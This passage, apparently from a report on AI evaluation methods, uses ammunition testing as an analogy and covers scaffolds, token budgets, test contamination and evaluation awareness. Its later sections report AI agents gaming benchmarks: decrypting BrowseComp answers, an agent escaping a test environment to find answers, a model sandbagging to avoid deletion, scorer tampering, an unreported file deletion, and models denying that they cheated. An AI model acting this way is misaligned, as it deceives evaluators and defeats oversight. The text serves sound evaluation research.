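Dream-7B's developers had sampled its replies at a temperature above zero, passed its HumanEval code through a separate clean-up program, and switched off a rule that ends a reply at certain strings. Xue and colleagues used the same method for every model, always taking the most confident prediction. The other large gap was for Dream-Coder-7B on MBPP, a second programming benchmark, where the published score was 75.9% and Xue and colleagues measured 62.4%. The developers had used 378 problems with no worked examples in the prompt, while Xue and colleagues used 500 problems and three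 examples, so the two MBPP scores came from different tests.

A median difference of two points is good evidence that the new harness has no general fault, but it is less useful for comparing two particular models. On HumanEval, dQwen3.5-9B scored 64.0%, which is 19.5 points ahead of Dream-7B under the researchers' own method but only 6.1 points ahead of Dream-7B's published score. The smaller lead isn't necessarily right, because dQwen3.5-9B might also have scored higher with the clean-up program. Readers can see this problem only because the paper lists every difference, not just the median.

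### When every model shifts by a different amount

A correction from a reference model is valid only if the harness shifts every model's score by about the same amount. The shift here is a model's score at one laboratory minus its score on the agreed harness. After the laboratory has applied the correction, the remaining error is

error = shift of the tested model − shift of the reference model

Suppose a laboratory sets the token budget too low. The reference model loses 5 points, so the laboratory adds 5 points to every score.

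| Model | Agreed harness | This laboratory | Shift | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 55% | −5 | 60% |
| Model A | 65% | 60% | −5 | 65% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | −20 | 55% |

Model A's replies are about as long as the reference model's, so the correction gives it the right score. Model B reasons at length and often runs out of tokens, and its corrected score is still 15 points too low. The laboratory therefore ranks Model A first by 10 points, when Model B should lead by 5. A correction that adds the same number to every score cannot fix this ranking because it does not change the order of the scores.

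A fault can shift two models' scores by different amounts even when it is unrelated to how the models work. If crashes hit 6% of tasks at random, a model that would otherwise solve 80% of tasks loses 4.8 points, and one that would solve 20% loses 1.2. The laboratory could divide both scores by 0.94, but only if it already knew that the crashes were random. Adding a fixed 5 points also fails near the top of the scale, where a score of 98% would become 103%.

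Xue and colleagues provide data for testing the assumption. They ran 14 model versions on MBPP with two prompt formats, one using the benchmark's special markers around the code and the other a plain code block, and kept everything else the same. Switching to the plain format changed scores by between −1.4 points, for LLaDA-8B, and +6.2 points, for the smallest dQwen3.5 model. A laboratory that used the plain format and took LLaDA-8B as its reference would add 1.4 points to every score to match the original format. This would raise the small model's score from 29.4% to 30.8%, although it scored 23.2% in the original format, so the correction would increase the error from 6.2 points to 7.6.

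A more similar reference model would not have solved the problem. An earlier version of the same small model, saved halfway through training, gained only 1.2 points from the plain format. Chance accounts for some of the difference, since MBPP has only 500 problems, but it would also affect any correction a laboratory applied. Larger changes to a harness can affect models even more unevenly. In the cybersecurity audit, a new scoring method raised one model's score by 41 points and lowered another's by 27.

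The assumption of equal shifts is much safer for cartridges than for AI models. The reference rounds are the same type as the ammunition under test, go through the same barrel and produce similar pressures. If an amplifier reads 5% low, it understates a 53,000 psi reference lot by 2,650 psi and a 55,000 psi test lot by 2,750 psi, so the correction is wrong by only 100 psi. Two AI models can differ in reply length, tool use and answer format, and the harness may treat each of these differently.

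### Using reference models to detect faults

Laboratories can use reference models to detect faults in a harness, but shouldn't use them to correct the scores of other models. If a frozen model scores 60% at four laboratories and 55% at a fifth, and chance can't explain the gap, then something is different at the fifth laboratory. To correct other models' scores, the laboratory would also have to assume that the gap shows how much the difference affects them.

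A matching score is weaker evidence, because a fault goes undetected if it doesn't affect the reference model. If the reference model in the example had written very short replies, its score would have been 60% at both places, and the laboratory would still have underrated Model B by 20 points. Using several reference models that behave differently would therefore be better, including one that reasons at length and one that uses tools heavily. The laboratories should also compare results task by task, because two harnesses can give a model the same total but different results on many of the tasks.

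Ammunition laboratories need corrections partly because they can't restore a worn barrel, and a new one will differ slightly too. AI laboratories can usually avoid corrections by copying the other laboratory's harness, changing one setting at a time until the scores agree, and rerunning the affected models. If a rerun is too expensive, a laboratory could estimate a correction from several reference models, provided their scores all shift by nearly the same amount and the cause is known. It should still publish the uncorrected score, and it should widen the margin of error to account for the spread of the shifts.

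## One standard test barrel or many real weapons

Even when laboratories' readings agree, they show only how ammunition performs in a test barrel. SAAMI warns against expecting its listed velocities from ordinary firearms, partly because their barrels vary in length. According to *Why does velocity differ from what's listed on the ammo box?*, the ammunition maker Hornady takes its published figures from SAAMI-specification barrels, and most rifle test barrels are 24 inches long. A customer's rifle may fire bullets at a higher or lower velocity.

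Velocities from one barrel are useful for comparing loads, but the loads may rank differently in another barrel. Suppose load A leaves a 24-inch test barrel at 2,800 feet per second and load B at 2,780. Suppose also that A loses 30 feet per second for each inch the barrel is shortened, and B loses 20. From a rifle with a 20-inch barrel, A leaves at 2,680 and B at 2,700, so B is now the faster load.

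### NATO's nominated weapons

An army needs to test more than velocity and pressure, because its weapons also have to load the next round. In a pressure test, the operator puts each cartridge into the chamber by hand. The test doesn't involve a magazine or the parts that feed, extract and eject cartridges, so an ammunition lot could meet every pressure and velocity limit and still jam a rifle.

NATO tests ammunition in real weapons as well as in standard barrels. Member countries nominate weapons from their own forces, and the ammunition has to work in these weapons. This is called the function and casualty test. "Function" refers to whether the weapon feeds, fires, extracts and ejects each round, and a "casualty" is a failure such as a misfire or a ruptured case.

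Such failures should be rare, so the test needs many rounds. Ammunition that fails on average once in 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-round test without a failure, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 rounds. Testers also need to examine each weapon's results separately. If they fire 100 rounds in each of ten weapons, and the ammunition fails 5% of the time in one weapon and never in the others, they can expect five failures in 1,000 rounds. That overall rate of 0.5% would hide a serious problem for the country that uses the weapon with the failures.

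A jam can also come from a worn magazine or a weak spring. Firing reference cartridges in the same weapon would help to show whether the weapon or the ammunition is at fault. An AI evaluator could similarly run a reference model in every scaffold. If a scaffold crashes with every model, the scaffold is probably at fault.

### The same settings or the best settings

AI evaluators also have to choose between one standard setup and several realistic ones. If every model gets the same prompt, scaffold and token budget, differences in their scores can't come from differences in those settings. But a model may do badly only because the common setup doesn't suit it. The alternative is elicitation, which means working to bring out a model's best performance on a test. An evaluator might rewrite the prompt, try other tools or allow more reasoning. This gives better evidence of what the model can do,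 but comparisons between models then depend partly on how much work went into each.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that has separate rules for scoring replies and for generating them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise generation depends on the purpose. An evaluator studying how models respond to one particular prompt should hold the prompt and settings constant, but one measuring what a model is capable of should find conditions that suit it, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its ability.

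This division is sensible because a more lenient grader raises a score without changing what the model wrote, whereas a better prompt can produce a better answer. But some settings affect both sides. An instruction to end with "Answer: B" is part of the prompt but is there to help the grader. Log-probability scoring removes the written reply. A standard would have to assign such settings to one side, and the safer choice is to treat a setting as scoring if it determines whether an answer is accepted. An evaluator could then reword the format instruction for a model that misunderstands it, provided the grader accepts the same answers from every model.

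The network also lets evaluators revise a scoring rubric after seeing early replies, since the rubric may miss some valid answers. They should then regrade every model's stored replies, including those from models tested months earlier, so that the scores stay comparable.

Elicitation can make a score too high as well as too low. Someone who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

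- two to five items for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

These shares are only a starting point, and the absolute number of items matters more. On a benchmark of 100 items, they would leave about 25 for the final score, which would lower the action level for a 20% limit on a dangerous ability from 12% to 4%. A developer who wants 100 items in the final test would need a benchmark of about 400 or would have to tune on a smaller share. Tuning on the final items makes the model look more capable than it is. That mistake would be less dangerous in a risk test than in an advertisement, but it could still lead to safeguards the model doesn't need.

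The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, although the network expects many of its practices to apply to them. By the same logic, the scaffold is part of generation because it affects what the agent does, and the program that checks the finished work is part of scoring. The scaffold can therefore vary with the purpose of the test, but the checking program should stay the same.

### Two models in three scaffolds

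How much a standard loses by fixing one scaffold depends on how much scaffolds change the results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each of the six combinations attempted the same 50 terminal tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark.

For a given model, the pass rates with any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four of the 50 tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. The range covering the middle 95% of these differences included zero for every comparison except the one with the largest gap. There were six comparisons, three pairs of scaffolds for each of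 two models. If all six true differences were zero and the comparisons were independent, the range would still exclude zero for at least one of them about 26% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that the choice of scaffold affects pass rates.

It is also weak evidence that the choice of scaffold doesn't matter. Suppose one scaffold solves 24 of 50 tasks and another solves 20, and both solve 17 of the same tasks. The first solves seven that the second misses, and the second solves three that the first misses. The gap is 8 points with a standard error of about 6, so a real difference of that size could easily go unnoticed. Someone with both scaffolds could also solve 27 tasks, or 54%, compared with 48% for the better scaffold alone.

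The difference in token use was much clearer, with tokens used per solved task varying by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds. Pass rates of 48% and 40% would account for a factor of only 1.2, so almost all of a 40-fold gap would have to come from the number of tokens the scaffolds used. A company that pays by the token could get very different bills from two scaffolds with similar pass rates.

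This cost difference can also lead to different scores. If the evaluator set the token budget to suit the scaffold that uses the fewest tokens, an agent in the one that uses the most would probably run out before finishing many of its tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, time limits similarly caused most of the score gap between the Codex and Terminus-2 scaffolds. An evaluator who fixes both the scaffold and a tight budget may therefore be measuring how efficient the scaffold is.

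Vats and Golev also found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which was the same with both models. Agents in Goose failed mostly because of reasoning errors. Those in OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at checking their work or to run out of turns, and those in OpenCode got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. These patterns are a better argument for a panel than the difference in pass rates, because a panel of scaffolds with different weaknesses is less likely to miss an ability the model has. But the study covered only two models, both much weaker than the best current ones, and a stronger model might recover from a scaffold's faults more often.

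### Choosing the best scaffold for each model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, republishes Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for combinations of a model and an agent program. Its chart includes every combination, but its leaderboard lists only the best one for each model. Listing the best result is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do, and it avoids penalizing a model because someone submitted it with a poor agent program.

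The drawback is that popular models get more chances. If developers submit ten equally good agents for one model, and each result has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A model with a single submission doesn't get this advantage. The popular model may also have a better agent because more people have worked on one. A leaderboard can remove the inflation in the top score by choosing the best agent on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as in the network's three-way split. It would have to run the same agents with every model to remove the advantage of a better agent.

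Using the same scaffold for two models may still give them different amounts of reasoning, because some scaffolds set or adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves. Epoch AI notes that evaluators can't always correct this or find out what the scaffold did.

### Scores at different token budgets

According to the network, models generally do better with more reasoning effort, but at a higher cost. The trade-off varies between subjects and can be especially marked in advanced mathematics. The guidance also refers evaluators to UK AISI's work on cybersecurity tasks, where success rates rose when the institute allowed larger budgets. A single score therefore describes a model at one budget, and models may rank differently at another. The following invented figures show how this can happen.

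| Tokens allowed per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 million | 55% | 55% |
| 10 million | 57% | 68% |

Model A is the better choice for a company with a budget of 100,000 tokens per task. Model B is better for one with a budget of 10 million, and it is also the greater concern if the tasks are dangerous. Under a standard that fixed the budget at 1 million, the two models would tie. That result would be accurate, but it would not help either company or a risk assessor.

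Evaluators can often measure the whole curve without repeating the test at every budget. They run each task once with the largest budget and record how many tokens the agent used to finish. If it solved a task after 600,000 tokens, the task counts as solved at 1 million but not at 100,000. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller budget. An agent that is told its budget may take shortcuts to stay within it, in which case the evaluator needs a separate run for each budget.

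The curve also shows whether the largest budget was large enough. Model A gains only 2 points from the last tenfold increase, while Model B gains 13, so Model B might do better with 100 million tokens. A risk assessment should therefore treat Model B's 68% as a lower bound, and the developer should either raise the budget or assume that the true figure is higher.

A user can also split a budget across several short attempts instead of one long one. This helps only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer network will know when an attempt has worked, but someone with ten different answers to a scientific question may not know which to trust. A budget should therefore cover all attempts together, and the test should give credit for the best one only where a real user could identify it.

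### A standard in two parts

A standard could use one fixed configuration for comparing models and a panel of scaffolds for decisions about risk.

| | Comparison | Risk decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One pinned version | A panel that includes the pinned version |
| Prompt | The same text for every model | Tuned to the model on separate items |
| Token budget | One or more fixed values | As much as a determined user could afford |
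| Scoring | The same for every model | The same for every model |
| Result | Average over repeated runs | Highest score in the panel |

The fixed configuration would serve as the test barrel. Any scaffold suits some models better than others, so a standards body should avoid one made by one of the competing developers, such as OpenAI's Codex, and choose a simple one that few developers have tuned their models for. A buyer who already knows which scaffold the model will run in should test it there, since the network also wants test conditions to resemble actual use as far as practical.

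A standards body could let each developer nominate its own scaffold, add several popular open-source ones and run the model in all of them. This panel of scaffolds would correspond to the nominated weapons. NATO wants ammunition to work in every weapon, so it matters most how the ammunition performs in the weapon with the most failures. But in a test for a dangerous ability, the highest-scoring scaffold matters most, because an attacker would choose that one.

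The action level for a single test also works for a panel. To claim that a model's true solve rate is below 20%, the developer would need a score at or below the action level in every scaffold. If the true rate is 20% or more in even one scaffold, the model has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing there, and therefore no higher chance of passing the whole panel. Adding scaffolds never makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass.

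Testing in several scaffolds causes more false alarms. With 100 items and an action level of 12%, a model with a true rate of 10% exceeds the level about 20% of the time in one scaffold. If results in five scaffolds were independent, it would exceed the level in at least one of them 67% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the scaffolds share the same items. With 400 items, the action level is 16% and these false alarms almost disappear.

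### Cost, unequal effort and outdated panels

A panel is expensive. At Terminal-Bench 4.0 prices, five runs in each of five scaffolds would cost between $2,500 and $240,000, not counting prompt tuning. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

Developers can save some of this by testing the most promising scaffold first. If its score is clearly above the limit, the model needs the extra safeguards and they can stop testing. A model that seems safe needs the whole panel, because the next scaffold might bring out the ability. A 50-task trial should eliminate only scaffolds that do much worse than the others, because 50 tasks were too few to separate most of the pairs that Vats and Golev compared. Buyers who just want to compare models don't need the panel.

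Unequal effort is harder to deal with. A developer's engineers may spend months learning how to get good results from their own model, while an outside laboratory may have only a week. The developer also wants high scores to advertise, but a low score on a dangerous ability may let it release the model with fewer safeguards. A standard could require the developer to use at least as good a scaffold and as large a budget in its risk tests as in its published capability results. This wouldn't guarantee a thorough effort, but it would prevent the developer from advertising its best agent and testing the risks of a weaker one.

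Evaluators can also equalise part of the tuning work by giving each model the same number of prompt revisions, or by using the same automated prompt optimiser with the same computing budget. Equal effort still doesn't mean equal success, since one model may improve after the first revision and another only after the fortieth, so the ranking should come from the fixed configuration. For the risk decision, evaluators should record the score on the tuning items after each round of changes. If the score was still clearly rising in the last few rounds, they haven't yet found the model's best performance.

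Panels of scaffolds will also go out of date much faster than NATO's panels of weapons. An army may keep a rifle for decades, while a developer can release a new version of a scaffold in weeks. A standards body could review the panel every few months and replace one or two scaffolds at a time, so that successive panels overlap. It could keep the fixed configuration for longer, so that old and new models can still be compared. When a new scaffold does much better than the panel, developers should rerun the risk tests on models already in use, because the old results no longer show what an attacker can achieve.

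NATO can list the weapons its members' forces use, but no standards body can list every scaffold that somebody might build, so even an up-to-date panel may underestimate a dangerous ability. One remedy is to set the action level further below the limit, by a margin based on past experience. If new scaffolds have typically raised scores by 5 points in the six months after a test, a developer with a 20% limit and 400 items could use an action level of 11% instead of 16%. The margin would also need regular revision, and it would not cover a model that deliberately did badly on the test.

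## Models that learn the test, recognise it or change afterwards

A model that deliberately does badly on a test illustrates a wider objection to the cartridge comparison, probably the strongest one. A cartridge produces the same pressure in a given barrel whether an inspector or a hunter fires it, and firing ten rounds leaves the rest of the lot unchanged. An AI model, however, may have trained on the test items, may behave differently when it recognises a test, and may have changed a month later.

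### Training on the test items

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer partly from memory, so its score overstates its ability on new tasks. If it remembers a share c of the items and solves a share p of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can solve 60% of new tasks and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test items scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Repeating the test doesn't expose the extra 8 points, because the model gives the same memorised answers every time. Running a reference model doesn't expose them either, because that checks for faults in the harness, and the harness has none.

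OpenAI released the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests rejected correct solutions, and the leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

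Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the unfixed code, and the harness then runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

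The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which had given o3 trouble. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, its highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

Faulty tests also give contaminated models a larger advantage. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name that the tests require, while a model that hasn't seen the fix may write equally good code and fail. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter that the description does not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning shows that it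 had memorised roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter.

To find out how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID. This is convincing evidence that the models had trained on at least some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points that added to their scores. Some of what the models remembered is also useful, since knowing a library's release notes helps a programmer fix bugs in it.

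Contamination does more harm in a test of safe behaviour than in a test for a dangerous ability, because it can make a model look safer than it is. When the test is for a dangerous ability, contamination raises the score and may cause a false alarm, which is a less serious mistake.

### What publication does to an AI test

SAAMI publishes the dimensions of its test barrels, the firing procedure and the limits. A manufacturer that uses this information to pass the test still has to make ammunition with the right pressure and velocity, so publication does no damage. Publishing the items of an AI test can spoil it, because developers collect much of their training data from public web pages and may collect the items without intending to cheat.

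An agent with internet access can also find published answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long web searches, and its makers encrypted the answers before publishing them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, Claude Opus 4.6 took the unusual structure of a question as a sign of a possible test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers with a password from the public code.

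In one configuration, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got eight of them right, so its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Encryption with a public password may keep readable answers out of training data, but it doesn't stop an agent that searches for them.

Even private test answers need protection from the agents being tested. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

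Publishing a test's procedure is much less harmful than publishing its items. A token budget or scoring rule helps other laboratories repeat the test without revealing any answers. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models may act more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. If the improvement appears only in tests, a detailed public description of a safety test could make its results less useful. A standards body could publish the settings and calculations in full but describe the scenarios only in general terms.

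### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They then asked each of the 12 models several questions about every record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. An answer that points to a test counts as 1 and one that points to real use counts as 0. With K questions, the score for a record is the average of the answers:

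P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

A record scores 0.8 if four of five answers point to a test. The researchers summarised each model's results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best in its family.

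In an earlier study, Needham and colleagues (2025) reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two studies used different records and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't reliably measure progress.

Measurements of awareness depend on the test setup, as other AI scores do. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Every model that judged the real conversations rated those generated by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The choice of generating model accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, although it should ideally account for none.

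The AUROC shows how well a model can recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Researchers can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but these are a poor guide to its ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, gives results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified 80% of evaluations, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator counting only the remarks would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

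The frequency of such remarks also varies between tests of the same model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on a web forum, reports remarks in 10–15% of behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1–3% for earlier models. Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, gives a rise from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few remarks in its tests and describes the count as a lower bound, partly because developers often withhold some of the reasoning text.

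### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it expects no real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

If a model recognises a share r of the test items and breaks a safety rule at a rate of b₁ when it recognises a test and b₀ when it doesn't, then

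measured rate = r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀

Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, but breaks the rule 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test items, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10% = 2%, a fifth of the rate in situations it takes for real use. Adding more items of the same kind would make the laboratory more confident in the 2% figure without correcting it.

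The evidence that current models behave like this is mixed. Some experiments alter the numbers inside a model that represent its awareness of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that this changes safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differ between models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes an experiment that reduced a model's remarks about testing and increased its misbehaviour, but warns that questions about the cause remain open.

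Other experiments edit the written reasoning and find much smaller effects. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes adding and removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of eight open-weight models. The effects were mostly small on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion.

These findings are compatible, because removing a remark may leave the recognition in place. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs of recognition in all six models it examined. A simple classifier that read their internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The small effects of editing are therefore weak evidence that recognition is harmless.

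*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A standard should allow evaluators to report that they could not reach a conclusion, since forcing a pass or a fail would hide the problem.

### Cheating across 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had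 to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

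The figures for Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA, and the others are from Gray Swan's own page. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be chance. Small differences are harder to interpret because each figure is an average of 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could therefore reflect consistent cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in many.

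Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent models from training on them. But a model can still recognise an unfamiliar test by its style. It may then cheat less because it thinks it is being observed, or more because it believes nothing real is at stake. Readers therefore can't tell from the cheating rate alone how much the model tends to cheat in general.

Models also cheat on tests that measure ability. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It used another model to search the records for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds, because that model may miss some.

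CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two forms of cheating in its own agent tests. In "solution contamination", an agent finds the answer instead of working it out, and in "grader gaming", it exploits the scoring. A score obtained either way does not show the ability it is supposed to represent.

### Models that change after the test

Cartridges from one lot change slowly with age, but their manufacturer can't alter them once they're sold. An AI developer that provides a model through an online service can replace the model overnight and keep the name. The developer can also withdraw the model, so that nobody can repeat the test.

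When Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks of mental-health support in *CARE-MH*, they found that some models behaved differently and some had been withdrawn. In these benchmarks, one language model answers people's questions and another grades the answers for qualities such as empathy and safety. On CounselBench, most reproduced scores were within 0.05 of the originals. On MentalBench, the original grader, GPT-4o, also gave nearly identical results when it graded the same models' answers. But the scores of DeepSeek-LLaMA and Qwen-3 shifted sharply, in some cases by more than 1.0.

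Sprigler and colleagues think the available versions of these models probably behave differently from the versions in the original study. This is plausible but not certain. They ran the models on their own computers from downloadable weights, so no online service could have replaced the models unnoticed. But the original study may have used different files or obtained the models elsewhere. Sprigler and colleagues asked the original team where the models had come from but received no reply. A checksum of each file would have shown whether the weights were the same.

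The original graders for the third benchmark, MentalChat16K, included GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, which their developers later withdrew. Sprigler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro grade the same stored answers instead. The newer graders gave consistently lower scores, especially for empathy and active listening, while safety scores changed less. A mental-health service that compared its new scores with its old ones could therefore conclude that its model had become less empathetic when only the grader had changed.

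Users of a hosted model can check for changes by running the same items at regular intervals. If a model solves 60% of 400 items, the difference between two runs has a standard error of at most √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 7 points could be chance. Comparing the results item by item makes the check more sensitive, but a developer could still change behaviour that the items don't cover.

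### What the remedies can fix

The available remedies work well against training on test items, fairly well against later changes to a model, and much less well against a model recognising the test.

| Remedy | Training on the items | Recognising the test | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public procedure, private items | Yes, while the items stay secret | No | No |
| Rotating equivalent items | Yes | Only recognition of particular items | No |
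| Blind data held by a neutral body | Yes | No | No |
| Exact model version | No | No | Yes |
| Items that resemble real use | No | Partly | No |

Private test items are expensive and hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI recommends them and cites its GDPVal benchmark, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. But the audit of SWE-bench Verified was possible only because the engineers could read the descriptions and tests. A private benchmark with the same faults might reject correct answers for years, so an independent auditor should inspect the items.

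Private items can also leak during use. When a laboratory tests a hosted model, it sends the items to the developer's computers, so it needs the developer's agreement not to keep them or train on them.

For items that do become public, OpenAI suggests password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive text that marks a file as test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. This works only if they do the search and people who copy the items also copy the string.

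Rotation limits the damage from a leak, because the maintainers regularly replace old items with new ones. They can then publish the retired items for anyone to audit. Making the new set equivalent to the old one is hard. Two random sets of 100 items can easily differ by several points in difficulty, and a reader may mistake that difference for a change in the model.

A frozen reference model can help to separate contamination from difficulty, provided that its training ended before either set existed. Such a model can't have seen any of the items, so the difference between its two scores reflects difficulty and chance. The estimated effect of contamination on another model is then

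(old score − new score) − (reference model's old score − its new score)

Suppose the reference model scores 50% on the old items and 47% on the new ones, and the model under test scores 80% and 65%. The estimate is 15 − 3 = 12 points. With 400 items in each set, its standard error is a little under 5 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The method assumes that the new items are harder by the same amount for both models, which is only roughly true if their abilities are very different.

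In July 2026, NIST started AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models for testing (NIST, 2026). Participation is voluntary. AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information. NIST warns against assuming that a model will do similarly well on other data.

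Blind data protects strongly against training on the items, but repeated testing can weaken that protection. A developer could submit many versions of a model and advertise the best result, which would tend to be too high, as on a leaderboard that lists only each model's best agent. Limiting submissions would reduce this bias.

AITE's public results will identify each model by name and include the dataset, metric, score and uncertainty. The name should include an exact version.

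A checksum identifies the exact version of a model with downloadable weights. For a hosted model, the developer has to provide a dated version and promise not to alter it. The same applies to a model used as a grader, but one with downloadable weights is safer because no developer can withdraw the laboratory's copy. Users can then tell which version a result describes. If the developer changes the model, the old result still describes the old version, and someone has to decide whether to test again.

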